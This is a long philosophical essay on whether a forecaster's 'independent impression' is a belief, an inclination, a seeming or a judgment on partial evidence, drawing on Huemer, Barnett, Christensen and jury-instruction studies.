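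People talk about independent impressions in the same way. While the forecaster is asleep, one of the colleagues could truly say that the forecaster's impression is 40%. So anyone who identifies impressions with seemings should probably say that a person has an impression if the matter would seem that way to them when they thought it through. This is a small change to the view, but it brings back some of the problems with appealing to what people would think in other circumstances.

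Huemer's best argument against the inclination view is that when something seems true to someone, that explains why they are inclined to believe it, which it couldn't do if the seeming were the same thing as the inclination. The student, for example, is inclined to answer 3 because 3 looks right. People can also be inclined to believe something for other reasons. Someone might be inclined to believe in heaven because they want to go there, even though it doesn't seem true to them.

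Earlenbaugh and Molyneux more or less accept this consequence. They compare intuitions to strong inclinations that people can't account for, so a philosopher who cites an intuition is like a diner who orders soup because they feel inclined towards it. But the student can account for the 3 by showing the working, and the forecaster can list the steps that lead to 40%. This is awkward for the inclination view and suggests that an impression may not be much like an intuition, since an intuition doesn't normally come with working.

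### Illusions of sight and of thought

The best reason to think that an impression is a seeming is that both can survive the loss of belief. Barnett uses a picture in which two regions are the same shade of grey, but one looks much darker. Viewers can cover the rest of the picture and confirm that the shades match. When they uncover it, one region looks darker again.

The Monty Hall problem has a similar effect on thought. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. To most people it seems that switching makes no difference, because two closed doors are left and the car could be behind either. In fact switching wins two times out of three, because the first pick is wrong that often, and whenever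 it is wrong, the car is behind the remaining door. Many people who understand and accept this argument still feel that the odds must be even.

Another of Barnett's examples is closer to disagreement. Basil solves a logic problem and then learns that she had taken a drug that makes normally reliable people get such problems wrong at least half the time. When she reads the problem again, it still seems to her that her answer follows, but she stops believing it. Unlike the Monty Hall contestant, Basil has an undercutting defeater rather than a proof that she is wrong. The forecaster is in a similar position after hearing the three colleagues' figures.

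The comparison with illusions explains several things that the belief account couldn't. Nobody accuses Barnett's viewers of holding contradictory beliefs about the two greys, and a bookmaker couldn't make money from them. They didn't choose to see one region as darker, just as Pat didn't choose to find the arguments for dualism weak. The viewers can also be rational while still seeing that region as darker.

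### Can it seem that something is 40% likely?

The forecaster's impression is a number, and it isn't clear what would have to seem true for the forecaster to have it. In other cases this is clear. It can seem that one shade of grey is darker than another, or that 3 is the right answer.

It might seem to the forecaster that *the chance of the catastrophe is 40%*. Probabilities can be part of what seems true. In the Monty Hall problem, each of the two closed doors seems to have a 50% chance of hiding the car. But that figure comes from a symmetry anyone can notice, since there is no obvious difference between the doors. Nothing similar supports the 40%. The exact product of the three steps is 39.2%, and if a slip on the calculator had given 44%, the forecaster would probably have found that just as convincing.

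Huemer himself has doubts about very precise seemings. Peter Markie imagines someone who looks at a walnut tree and to whom it just seems, for no reason, that somebody planted it on 24 April 1914. He argues that phenomenal conservatism would absurdly give this person some justification for believing it. Huemer replies, among other things, that such an experience is hard to imagine and that people may not be able to have it. It is just as hard to imagine a catastrophe seeming 39.2% likely.

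The catastrophe might even seem likely to the forecaster, even though their impression is that it probably won't happen. Each of the three steps seems likely, and a story made up of likely steps can easily seem likely as a whole. The forecaster has to multiply the probabilities to see that the whole story is less likely than not.

A second suggestion confuses the strength of a seeming with its content. On this suggestion, it *weakly* seems to the forecaster that the catastrophe will happen, and 40% measures how strongly it seems so. But when someone thinks about rolling a fair die, it seems quite clear to them that the chance of a six is one in six, and it doesn't faintly seem that the die will land on six. A faint seeming is more like a hazy memory of having locked the front door. Also, if the strength of the seeming matched the probability, it would have to seem to the forecaster, more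 strongly, that the catastrophe *won't* happen. But a forecaster can give 40% without feeling pulled in either direction.

The most promising suggestion is that the seeming is about the evidence. Barnett describes an inclination roughly as the way some body of evidence seems to a person to point. On this view, the forecaster has an impression of 40% because the records and arguments *seem* to support 40%. This avoids the objection that defeated the view of an impression as a *belief* about what the core evidence supports, because the answer in the book changes what the student believes about the problem but not what the problem seems to support.

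Still, the evidence doesn't strike the forecaster all at once as supporting 40%. Huemer can answer this because he thinks there are *inferential appearances*, in which it seems to someone that a conclusion must be true, or is likely to be true, given certain premises. When people multiply 37 by 48 on paper, it seems right to them that 30 times 48 is 1,440, that 7 times 48 is 336, and that adding these gives the answer, even though 1,776 doesn't look right by itself in the way that 4 looks right as the sum of 2 and 2. Similarly, each of the forecaster's three values might seem right, and it might seem that 40% follows from them, even if 40% doesn't seem right by itself.

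This account explains well how a calculation can rest on seemings, but it only moves the problem back to the three values. Perhaps 0.65 or 0.75 would have seemed as right for the safeguards as 0.7. If every value could have been 0.05 higher or lower without seeming less right, the product could have been anywhere from about 32% to about 48%, and the way things seem to the forecaster fits every figure in that range. The forecaster reached 40% by settling on one value for each step, which is an act rather than a seeming.

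A defender of the seeming account could give up exact figures and treat the impression as a range, or as something vague like "well below certain but far from negligible". That may describe more accurately what many forecasters have in mind. But the forecaster can report 40%, average it with the other figures and later find out that it was too high, so the more precise state also needs explaining.

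### Whose seemings count

If these problems can be solved and 40% does seem right to the forecaster, phenomenal conservatism implies that the forecaster has some justification for believing that the chance is 40%, unless there is a defeater. The colleagues' figures are both kinds of defeater, because they are evidence for a lower chance and also evidence that the forecaster made a mistake.

But Huemer's principle covers only cases without defeaters, so it doesn't determine what the forecaster should believe next. If the colleagues' figures cancelled the forecaster's justification completely, the forecaster should adopt their average, about 7%. At 15%, the forecaster is still giving the original 40% a quarter of the weight, and the principle can't show that this is the right amount.

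The principle might also seem to favour the forecaster because it concerns how things seem *to the person forming the belief*, and the colleagues' figures seem right only to the colleagues. Huemer accepts this basic asymmetry in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*. If it seems to you that p, you have some reason to believe p, but merely learning that it seems so to someone else gives you none unless you also have evidence that they are reliable.

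He argues that people can't do without this trust in themselves. To check whether your own seemings are reliable, you would have to use other seemings, which you would also have to check, and so on for ever. You can check other people's seemings without this regress, because you can use your own to do it. For example, you have plenty of evidence that when other people seem to see a squirrel, there is usually a squirrel.

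Other philosophers deny that trust in oneself can come first in this way. In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, Zagzebski (2013) argues that anyone who has basic trust in their own faculties must, to be consistent, trust other people's in the same way. Huemer also acknowledges the difficulty with favouring oneself. Two people with conflicting intuitions can't both be right, so someone who always sided with their own would in effect be claiming to be the most reliable person in the world.

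Ralph Wedgwood argues in *The Moral Evil Demons* (2010) that people may base moral beliefs directly on their own current intuitions without any independent reason to think these are reliable. They can't base beliefs directly on someone else's intuition, only on the information that the other person has it. This asymmetry comes from the difference between having an intuition and knowing about one, so Wedgwood doesn't need to claim that anybody's intuitions are special.

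If having an intuition counts for more than knowing about one, a person may favour a current intuition over an earlier one simply because it is current. Mogensen gives an example in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*. Mogensen imagines reading about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop there only because it hits one person. At first it seems permissible to turn the trolley. After a cigarette break, Mogensen rereads the description just as carefully, and now it seems wrong. Mogensen still knows about the first intuition but no longer has it. Favouring the second for that reason seems arbitrary, and Mogensen thinks the right response is to suspend judgment.

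Wedgwood defends his view with a different example. If he learned that he would one day find it admirable for the police to torture suspects, he would conclude that his moral sense was going to get worse, and he wouldn't become any less opposed to torture. Mogensen agrees that this would be reasonable, but he thinks it is because Wedgwood knows a lot about his present state of mind and nothing about what will change it, which gives him independent grounds for suspecting that something will go wrong. There are no such grounds in the trolley case. Mogensen concludes that, other things being equal, knowing about another person's moral intuition gives you as much initial reason to believe it as having it yourself.

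Mogensen seems right about the trolley, and estimates work much the same way. If the forecaster went through the steps on Monday and got 40%, then did so equally carefully on Tuesday and got 20%, it would be odd to ignore Monday's figure because it was a day old.

For the forecaster and the three colleagues, though, the dispute makes little difference. The forecaster already has reason to trust the colleagues, so Huemer would count their figures too. He thinks that justified standoffs between people who know each other's evidence are possible but rare, and that people who refuse to defer are often just attached to their own opinions. The asymmetry would matter more if the three figures came from strangers, because Huemer would want some evidence that the strangers were reliable before giving their figures any weight.

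### Where a seeming comes from

A common objection to phenomenal conservatism is that some seemings have bad origins. Markie describes two people panning for gold who look at the same gold nugget, and it seems to both of them that it is gold. One is an expert who has learned to recognise gold, while the other is a novice whose strong desire to find gold makes the nugget look like gold. The expert seems to have a much better reason to believe it. But if the novice doesn't know that the desire has this effect and has no other defeater, Huemer's principle gives the novice some justification too.

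Susanna Siegel describes a similar case in which Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. Because of this belief, his face looks angry to her, although it wouldn't to anyone else. If the look of his face then justifies her belief, an unjustified belief has produced its own support.

Huemer describes several replies from defenders in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Matthew Skene suggests that critics may be confusing Jill with her belief, and that she is irrational even though the belief is rational. Chris Tucker thinks Jill is justified but blameworthy, and lacks something else that knowledge requires. Huemer compares her to someone who has a hallucination and doesn't know that their own earlier action caused it. Such a person can hardly be blamed for trusting their eyes at that moment. These replies make it easier to accept that Jill has *some* justification, but they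 are less helpful for deciding how much weight to give her view of Jack.

Independent impressions can have a version of this problem that doesn't involve desire or prejudice. Suppose the forecaster has spent ten years among people who often remark that safeguards never work. The forecaster has forgotten nearly all of these conversations, but when the question comes up, a 0.7 chance of failure seems right. The forecaster then honestly sets aside everyone else's opinion and reports 40%. The 40% still reflects those people's opinions, because they helped to produce the 0.7. If the three colleagues belong to the same circle, averaging their figures with the 40% counts some of the same opinions twice.

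The forecaster may still be justified in trusting the 0.7 if their circle knew a great deal about safeguards. The expert prospector presumably learned to recognise gold from other people too. But the 0.7 isn't independent. Aird's definition excludes any adjustment for the fact that others hold a view, while Huemer's principle applies to a seeming whatever its source, as long as the person has no reason to doubt it. So a seeming about the catastrophe may not be an independent impression, even if every independent impression is a seeming. That depends on how the seeming arose, which the forecaster may not be able to discover by introspection.

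### White's objection

Another objection to Huemer's principle comes from probability theory. *Problems for Dogmatism* (White 2006) raises it against *dogmatism*, a view about perception associated with Jim Pryor. Dogmatists think that if it looks to you as if you have hands, you can be justified in believing that you do without first having a reason to rule out illusions, such as plastic replicas. Phenomenal conservatism extends this idea to every kind of seeming, so the objection applies to it too.

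The argument also works for the student. Before starting the problem, the student thinks there is a 30% chance of getting 3 and being right, a 10% chance of getting 3 and being wrong, and a 60% chance of getting something else. So the student is 90% confident of not being misled into answering 3. Getting 3 rules out the last possibility, so the other two must now add up to 100%. The student should be 75% confident that 3 is right and 25% confident that it is a mistake.

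The student's confidence of not being misled has fallen from 90% to 75%. It couldn't have risen, because getting 3 is what would happen if the student were being misled in this way. The student also can't be more confident that the answer is 3 than that they aren't being misled, so however right 3 seems, they can't end up more than 90% confident of it. In general, nobody can become very confident of something because it seems true unless they were already at least that confident that the seeming wouldn't mislead them. White concludes that a seeming justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for ruling out the ways it might mislead them.

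One reply is that this prior confidence might be necessary without being what justifies the belief. Others question the link between credences and reasons. *On having no reason* gives the example of an unfamiliar card game. At first you treat every outcome as equally likely because you know nothing about the game. Then you learn the rules, which give the same odds. You now have a reason for your credences, although none of them has changed. If so, a seeming might give someone a reason without raising their credence in the way White's argument assumes.

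Miller's *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist* places the mistake in the assumption about what the student learns. In the calculation, the student learns only that *3 seems right*. Dogmatists think that an experience also directly supports what it is about, so the student's confidence that *the answer is 3* could go straight up to 95%. The student would then have to be at least 95% confident of not being misled, which is more than at the start. This doesn't break any rule of probability, because those rules govern how a change in one credence should affect the others, not which credence an experience should change first. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* also argues that having an experience and believing that one has had it differ in their force as evidence.

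Miller's reply is more convincing for hands than for sums. The student had an estimate of how often the working goes wrong, and expected one in four answers of 3 to be mistakes. If that estimate was good, it would be overconfident to jump to 95% just because 3 looks right. The forecaster is in a similar position, because once the colleagues have given their figures, the forecaster treats the 40% as the output of one more fallible judge, just as White treats a seeming in his calculation. So White's objection may well reduce what an impression can justify, but it gives no reason to deny that the impression is a seeming.

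### Illusions and mistakes

People don't control their seemings, so it is natural to say that only what they do with them can be rational or irrational. Siegel's example is a possible exception. Jack's face looks angry to Jill because she already believes, unreasonably, that he is angry, and someone could say that her experience inherits the belief's fault. Skene and Tucker reply that the fault is in Jill herself. Even if Siegel is right, her argument doesn't extend to ordinary illusions, which don't come from unreasonable beliefs.

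If an impression is only a seeming, then forgetting the third step and getting 56% should be no more of a failing than seeing a stick in water as bent. Huemer suggests that if an inference seems perfectly good to someone and they have no reason to doubt it, they should rationally accept the conclusion, even if the inference is fallacious, because they couldn't explain why they refused. But people know that carelessness leads to errors, and that knowledge is a defeater. So a forecaster who rushed would be unjustified in believing the 56%, while one who was careful but unlucky might be justified.

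That may be a fair verdict on the *belief*. But suppose the forecaster had been careful and had never believed the 56% figure, perhaps because the colleagues gave their figures first. It would still be a bad estimate of what the three steps imply. This supports Barnett's view that an impression can itself be irrational, and that view is hard to reconcile with the comparison to an illusion.

Intellectual seemings and independent impressions also respond differently to correction. The stick still looks bent however well someone understands refraction, and the set-theory principle still seems true to someone who knows Russell's proof. But the forecaster abandons the 56% as soon as they notice the missing step and multiply by 0.7. An independent impression survives learning that other people disagree, but it isn't supposed to survive the discovery of a flaw in the working.

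The Monty Hall problem shows that an independent impression can differ from an intellectual seeming. Someone who has followed the proof may still feel that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. If asked for their own view, leaving aside what anybody else thinks, they would say that switching wins two times out of three. They worked that out from the argument, without deferring to anyone, so it is their independent impression, even though one half still seems right to them.

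A defender of the seeming account could reply that the proof also seems right, and that this seeming is the one that counts. But the two seemings conflict, so the person has to decide which to go by, and does so by thinking about the reasons for each. An impression reached this way is a judgment about what the reasons support.

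## Whether it is a judgment on part of one's evidence

Judging *from* some evidence is different from having a view *about* what that evidence supports. The student believes that the maths problem supports 4, but still gets 3 when working from it. Barnett identifies the impression with the student's judgment that the answer is 3, which is based on only part of the evidence because it leaves out the book's answer.

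Barnett compares this to what courts ask of jurors. Suppose the police have clear video of a defendant committing a crime, but collected it without a search warrant. The judge tells a juror who has already seen the video to decide the case without it. The juror may conclude that the rest of the evidence doesn't prove the defendant guilty, while remaining sure that he did it. These judgments don't conflict, because they rest on different bodies of evidence.

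Barnett calls the juror's verdict a *conditional judgment*, meaning a judgment on evidence that differs from what the person actually has. Most conditional judgments add to the person's evidence, as when someone says that if the train leaves on time they will be home by six. The juror instead leaves some evidence out, and so does the forecaster, whose 40% is the chance of the catastrophe judged without the three colleagues' figures.

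On this account, an impression can be an exact number because people often reach judgments by calculating, whereas it was hard to see how a catastrophe could *seem* 40% likely. The account also explains why the forecaster won't pay 40 cents for the one-dollar ticket. People base their bets on everything they know, and the 40% is based on only part of it.

### Bets on lost evidence

*Six Roles for Inclination* explains conditional judgments using the view, which Barnett admits is crude, that beliefs are simply dispositions to bet. A conditional belief is then a disposition to accept a conditional bet, where money changes hands only if some condition is met. For example, someone might bet that a candidate will win the presidency on condition that she wins Ohio. If she loses Ohio, nobody pays. On this view, Ash's impression is her willingness to bet on her own answer, on condition that she somehow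 loses the evidence of Violet's answer.

This sounds like the view that an impression is what a person *would* believe without the testimony, but it gives a different result when Ash is too anxious to solve problems alone. She can accept the conditional bet now, while she is calm and has her working in front of her.

Barnett concedes that the idea of losing evidence is obscure, and its most natural reading gives the wrong price. Suppose the forecaster can buy the one-dollar ticket today, but the sale takes effect only if the colleagues' emails disappear overnight and everyone forgets them. The emails' disappearance doesn't affect whether the catastrophe happens. The forecaster has read them and should use them to set today's price, so the ticket is still worth 15 cents.

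A different condition works better, and Barnett's own examples suggest it. Suppose the sale takes effect only if it turns out that the three colleagues picked their figures at random. In that case the figures would reveal nothing about the catastrophe, and 40 cents would be a fair price. The forecaster no longer has to imagine losing any evidence, only to suppose that some of it is worthless, which is an ordinary supposition like the one about Ohio. (It mustn't carry any news of its own. If the colleagues would have picked at random only because they were hiding something terrible, the price should be higher.)

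### Taking evidence out of a probability

The account also has a mathematical version. Let H be the claim that the catastrophe will happen, and let Pr be a starting probability function, which gives the probability of every claim before any evidence comes in. The impression is then Pr(H | core), the probability of H given the core evidence. The final credence is Pr(H | core and testimony). Bayes' theorem connects the two, and is easiest to use with odds:

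final odds = odds on the core evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the colleagues' figures would be if the catastrophe were going to happen with how probable they would be if it weren't, given the core evidence in both cases. The forecaster's final credence of 15% is the same as odds of 3:17. If the likelihood ratio is 9:34, the colleagues were nearly four times as likely to give such figures if no catastrophe is coming. To take the testimony out again, the forecaster divides by this ratio:

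(3/17) ÷ (9/34) = (3 × 34) / (17 × 9) = 102/153 = 2/3

Odds of 2:3 correspond to a probability of 40%, so the calculation recovers the impression.

But the forecaster averaged four figures and never estimated a likelihood ratio, so the only way to find the 9:34 is to compare the 15% with the 40%, which assumes that the forecaster already knows the impression. The final credence alone doesn't determine the impression, because 15% would also result from an impression of 50% and a ratio of 3:17. The ratio for the colleagues' figures also depends on the impression. If the forecaster had started at 20%, the average would have been 10%, and the same three figures would have had a ratio of 4:9.

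Philosophers of science face a related difficulty called the problem of old evidence. A common way to measure how strongly evidence supports a theory is by how much the theory's probability would rise if someone learned the evidence. But astronomers had known about a small drift in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed that general relativity predicted it. They couldn't learn about the drift again, although it clearly supported the theory. As *Six Roles for Inclination* notes, a natural response is to ask how far the theory's probability would fall if astronomers lost the evidence.

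There is no agreed rule for working out how probable H is on only part of one's evidence. The standard rule for gaining evidence is conditionalization, which moves a person from Pr(H) to Pr(H | E) on learning E. Barnett asks whether "de-conditionalization" makes sense. Michael Titelbaum has proposed that people should respect their conditional probabilities whether they gain or lose evidence. This helps someone who already has a definite value for Pr(H | core), but a person who heard the colleagues' figures before thinking about the question may not have one, and would then have to work through the steps to get it.

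The formula has a more basic problem in logic and mathematics. Every probability function gives logical truths a probability of 1. If p follows from the logic problem, then Pr(p | core) is 1, whatever Ash writes on her sheet. So if Ash makes a mistake and gets not-p, the formula assigns her an impression she doesn't have. It also can't represent her doubts about p after she sees Violet's answer, because no further evidence can lower a probability of 1.

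The forecaster who forgets the third step and gets 56% has the same problem. Any probability function that gives the three steps 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 must give the catastrophe about 39%. One could use a function that breaks the rules wherever the person does, but those rules justified dividing by the likelihood ratio. The formula therefore describes the impression of someone who never makes a slip, and real people's impressions can fall short of that.

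### What goes and what stays

Setting aside an opinion also means setting aside anything that rests on it. In an example from *Six Roles for Inclination*, Ash must say whether a formula is a tautology. She makes a truth table, which lists every way the formula's parts could be true or false, and finds that the formula is true on every line. She is sure of the table but less sure what "tautology" means. She remembers it as a word for a logical truth, so her answer is yes. Then she sees that Violet disagrees and decides that "tautology" probably means a contradiction.

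Under this new definition, Ash's own table seems to show that the answer is no. But Barnett thinks Ash's impression is still yes. Her only reason for adopting the definition was Violet's answer, so if she sets that answer aside, she must set aside the definition too.

By contrast, the logician who rechecked her work because of a teammate's answer and found a real mistake can keep the correction. Supposing that the teammate answered at random gives the right result in both cases, because a random answer would be no reason to change a definition, but a dropped negation sign would still need fixing.

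It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Suppose the forecaster sees the colleagues' low figures, rereads the records and now feels that the chance of the safeguards failing is nearer 0.5 than 0.7, which would lower the result to 28%. The forecaster hasn't found an error or learned anything new. Perhaps the second reading was fairer, or perhaps the low figures simply pulled the number down. The forecaster may not know what justifies the change, and so may be unable to apply Barnett's test.

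A person's confidence can depend on opinions she expects others to form. Barnett imagines Erika, who finds a philosophical question that nobody has studied. After some thought, one answer, p, seems right to her. But she expects that philosophers she respects will soon disagree, so she divides her confidence among p and its likely rivals. Setting aside only existing opinions would leave her with no view of her own. Barnett thinks she should set aside expected disagreement as well, at least when working out her philosophical views. If all philosophers took it into account, they would end up agnostic about the hardest questions.

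Barnett doesn't want people to set aside everything they know about their own reliability, though. A member of an admissions committee might learn that she tends to rate men above equally good women. This is higher-order evidence, but she should use it to correct her ratings, even when the committee wants her independent view. Similarly, a philosopher who knows that she overvalues elegant theories may reasonably mark them down.

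Barnett explains the difference by how each policy would affect a group. Ignoring disagreement and ignoring a bias both make individuals less accurate. But if everyone took full account of disagreement, the variety of views would disappear, whereas people who corrected their biases would still disagree about many things. Barnett also cares about sincerity, and allows that a philosopher who is more creative when defending uncorrected views might sometimes leave them uncorrected. So what an independent impression should take into account depends partly on its purpose.

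This test is harder to apply when people learn about their biases from one another. If the forecaster's past estimates were on average twice the rate at which the disasters happened, an impression of 20% would be more sensible than 40%. But if the only sign of bias is that the forecaster's estimates are always higher than the colleagues', correcting for it would bring the colleagues' opinions back into the impression.

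The last example in *Six Roles for Inclination* is about a historian who thinks that a historical figure believed p, while other historians disagree. Part of the historian's case is that the figure's contemporaries thought he believed p. These are other people's opinions on the question at issue, but it would be absurd to set them aside, since some of the contemporaries may have talked to him. Barnett accepts this and leaves open exactly which opinions to set aside.

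Distinguishing witnesses from fellow inquirers may help. The contemporaries are witnesses, and every historian can weigh what they thought. Other historians are fellow inquirers, trying to answer the same question from the surviving material, so the historian should set their conclusions aside. The same distinction applies to the engineer's hunch that might lie behind the forecaster's 0.7. The forecaster can keep the hunch if the engineer maintained the safeguards for years, but should set it aside if the engineer has only read the same records as the forecaster. Several forecasters might still rely on the same engineer, so applying this distinction doesn't make their impressions statistically independent.

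### Whether people can do it

In 1932, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that instructing jurors to limit how they use evidence demands "a mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers. Many lawyers and psychologists agree with him. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that they are too pessimistic and that such instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others.

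Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and that telling jurors to ignore it didn't remove the effect. Jurors may comply more if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

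A newer series of experiments shows how large the remaining effect can be. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) recruited 1,432 people in the United States to act as jurors online. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence about an employee accused of stealing $5,200 from a safe. The case could reasonably go either way. Some participants also heard about an illegal wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft, and some of these received one of four instructions to disregard it. The odds ratios below compare each group's odds of voting guilty with those of people who never heard about the wiretap. The percentages are calculated from the reported odds.

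| What participants heard | Odds ratio | Share voting guilty |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 1 | about 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 12.52 | about 94% |
| Wiretap, told to disregard it | 3.63 | about 82% |
| Wiretap, told that it violated the defendant's rights | 3.70 | about 83% |
| Wiretap, told that ignoring it is hard and to make an effort | 2.31 | about 75% |
| Wiretap, offered $0.50 to match the majority who hadn't heard it | 2.40 | about 75% |

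All four instructions helped, but none brought guilty votes back to 56%. In the same experiments, information about the defendant's criminal record had no significant effect on verdicts, so there was no bias for an instruction to remove.

The 75% rate of guilty votes among participants offered the payment could partly reflect good predictions, even though the payment looks like the best test of whether people can form a view as if they had never heard the wiretap. A small majority of the participants who didn't hear the wiretap voted guilty, so anyone who predicted this correctly should have voted guilty too, to win the 50 cents. The other three instructions don't have this problem.

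Jurors may fail to ignore evidence because they are unwilling to ignore it. Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Intentionally Biased* that this is the usual explanation. In one of their studies, people had to predict how someone else would answer a multiple-choice question. They first said whether they would use the correct answer if they knew it, and the researchers then showed it to some of them at random. Knowing the answer distorted predictions only among people who had said they would use it. This suggests that some people can set aside an answer they know, although those who had said they wouldn't use it may have differed in other ways.

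In another study, with 571 participants, the evidence against a man accused of two murders was weak apart from an intercepted phone call in which he confessed. When the judge said the recording was too poor to be reliable, many participants voted not guilty. This took very little bracketing, because someone who believes the judge no longer thinks the recording is good evidence. Guilty votes also fell when the judge explained the consequences of allowing searches without a warrant. This is stronger evidence of bracketing, because the confession was as convincing as before and some participants left it out once they saw a reason to.

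Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested a package of measures meant to help jurors ignore such evidence. The case was a fatal shooting in a bar, and the inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. Jurors given the package were asked to commit in advance to ignoring inadmissible evidence and to advise future jurors on how to do it. They were also told why the conviction was inadmissible, and they heard the defence lawyer question the prosecution's motives for mentioning it. In a trial with 624 participants, the odds of a guilty vote were 1.47 times as high with the judge's instruction alone as with the package added, a difference that only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. But the old conviction had almost no effect on verdicts even without the package, and jurors given the package convicted less often than people who had never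 heard of the conviction, so the package may have made jurors more lenient rather than helped them ignore the evidence.

Jurors mostly have to set aside facts about the case, whereas the forecaster has to set aside other experts' opinions, so medical second opinions are a closer comparison. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues' *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a randomized trial that tested whether another doctor's diagnosis influenced specialists reading slides of skin biopsies. It did, and sometimes moved them from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Even specialists who said they were "not at all influenced" by earlier diagnoses were affected, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). These specialists didn't know they were moving towards a colleague's diagnosis,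 though doing so can be reasonable. The researchers recommend that doctors who want an independent second opinion keep the first one hidden.

The forecaster should write down the 40% before opening the colleagues' emails. A forecaster who reads the emails first and then tries to ignore them might reach 25% and sincerely report it as an independent impression.

That 25% is not an impression if an impression must be *causally* free of other people's opinions. On Barnett's account it is one, because a conditional judgment depends on what the person is supposing, and this forecaster is judging how likely the catastrophe is if the colleagues' figures are worthless. It may be a poor impression, though, because the figures have influenced a judgment that was supposed to leave them out. Barnett's account seems better, since nearly everyone's thinking about a large question has been shaped by opinions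 they no longer remember.

### Basil and Sage

Barnett uses a second version of the story about Basil and the drug to argue that impressions can be rational or irrational. This time Basil and another logician, Sage, know before they start that they have taken the drug. They also know from past trials that it leaves them right about half the time on hard problems. Basil correctly works out that p is true. Sage loses track of a negation sign and concludes that p is false. Because of the drug, neither trusts their own result, and both end up with a credence of 0.5 in p.

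Nothing is wrong with either final credence, but Basil reasoned perfectly and Sage made a mistake. Barnett finds the difference in what they think when they set aside the drug. Basil might say that if the drug is a dud, p is definitely true, while Sage might say p is definitely false. The problem itself supports p, so only Basil's impression is fully rational.

Someone could object that Sage's only fault is the past slip with the negation sign, which doesn't make Sage's present state of mind irrational. *Six Roles for Inclination* replies with the example of Ash and Jet, who are equally good at logic. Ash correctly gets q, Jet mistakenly gets not-q, and both move to a credence of 0.5 when they learn that they disagree. If either then found out that the other had guessed at random, they would go back to their original answer, which is right in Ash's case and wrong in Jet's. So Jet's mistake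 still affects what he is ready to conclude, although for now it makes no difference to his credence.

This standard is strict because it makes any error in logic a failure of rationality. The student who checked the working twice and still got 3 would have an irrational impression. Barnett only needs "irrational" to mean that the impression doesn't fit the evidence it is supposed to be based on, not that the student was careless or to blame. The standard is less demanding for the forecaster, because incomplete records of past emergencies might reasonably support anything from 30% to 45%. But the 56% is wrong given the forecaster's own values for the three steps.

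Barnett connects this with Adam Elga's worry about conciliationism. If someone has 99 peers and gives everyone equal weight, their own thinking counts for one hundredth of the result, and they might as well take a poll. Barnett replies that their thinking is still subject to rational standards, even when they decline to trust it. Forgetting the third step would be just as much of a mistake if the forecaster had 99 colleagues, even though it would hardly change the average.

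### Why it feels like one's own

If the juror sets aside the video and concludes that the defendant is innocent, she won't feel that this is what she really thinks. That is still puzzling, because the forecaster also sets aside some of the evidence but can defend the 40% with conviction.

Barnett explains this by the kind of evidence each of them leaves out. Higher-order evidence gives people a reason to distrust their thinking but doesn't take that thinking away, so Basil can still go through her proof of p without seeing anything wrong with it. If she had to argue for not-p, she might feel that she was trying to trick her audience. The juror, by contrast, has seen the defendant commit the crime, so she knows exactly what is wrong with any argument that he is innocent.

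This is right about Basil and the juror, but the kind of evidence may not be what matters. Suppose again that the three colleagues have read a confidential report on the safeguards. Their figures are now evidence about the safeguards themselves, not just a sign that the forecaster may have reasoned badly. Yet the 40% would feel as much the forecaster's own as before, because the forecaster can't learn what the report found from three bare numbers. Or suppose the juror never saw the video, but overheard a clerk say that it proves the defendant guilty. She might be almost certain of his guilt and still sincerely say that the case presented in court looks weak to her.

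The original juror's judgment feels insincere because she has to ignore a reason she can see for herself. An independent impression never requires this, since it still reflects any reasons that other people have shared. If the colleagues showed the forecaster the report, the forecaster might no longer defend the 40% with conviction, but then the impression would no longer be 40% either.

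## Christensen's independence principle

The forecaster can defend the 40% with conviction but still has to decide how far to trust it. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen (2011) argues that when someone decides how much weight to give another person's belief, and so whether to change their own, they must do so "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" their own initial belief. Under this principle, the forecaster can't decide how far to trust the 40% by asking whether the three steps are sound.

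### The restaurant bill

Two friends go out to dinner and agree to add a 20% tip, split the total and round up to the nearest dollar. They have often done this in their heads, and when they have disagreed, a calculator has favoured each of them equally often. Tonight the bill is $71.20. One friend gets $43 and the other gets $45. (Half the bill is $35.60 and the tip on that is $7.12, which makes $42.72, so $43 is right.)

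The friend who got $43 might argue that the answer is $43, so anyone who gets $45 has made a mistake, and their answer is no reason for doubt. This begs the question, because it assumes the sum was right in order to dismiss evidence that it was wrong. As Christensen points out, a beginner could use the same argument to dismiss any number of experts.

The principle covers the reasoning behind a disputed answer as well as the answer itself. Otherwise, the friend could say that the shares come to $42.72 before rounding, so $45 can't be right. She wouldn't have mentioned her answer of $43, but she would still be relying on the calculation that produced it.

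Christensen's (2018) *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* uses two maths tests to show why the friend couldn't simply keep relying on the sum and weigh the disagreement against it. In the first, a student knows that the examiners assigned the right answers to the letters A to E at random, so before reading question 8, the student should be 20% confident that the answer is C, "15". The question turns out to be 2.5 × (9 − 3), and the student becomes almost certain of C. In the second, a student works out the same sum, gets 15, and then learns that they had taken a drug that makes people get four out of five such problems wrong while feeling clear-headed. This student's confidence should fall to about 20%.

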